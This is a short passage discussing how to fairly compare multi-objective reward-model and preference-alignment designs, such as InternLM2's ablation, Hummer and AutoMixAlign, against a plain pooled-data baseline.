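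InternLM2's ablation and the Hummer result without hybrid sampling are closer to controlled comparisons, because each changes one part of the method and keeps the training data the same. But plain pooling can be a weak baseline, as it was in some of the AutoMixAlign experiments with DPO.

A fair test would give every design the same pairs and the same tuning budget, since the alternatives have their own settings to tune, such as Meta's threshold of 0.15 or the strengths of the preference vectors. It should also include realistic tagging errors, which can't affect a pooled model because it uses no tags. The result may well depend on model size, because larger reward models seem to lose less from pooling, so a more complicated design could recover less.
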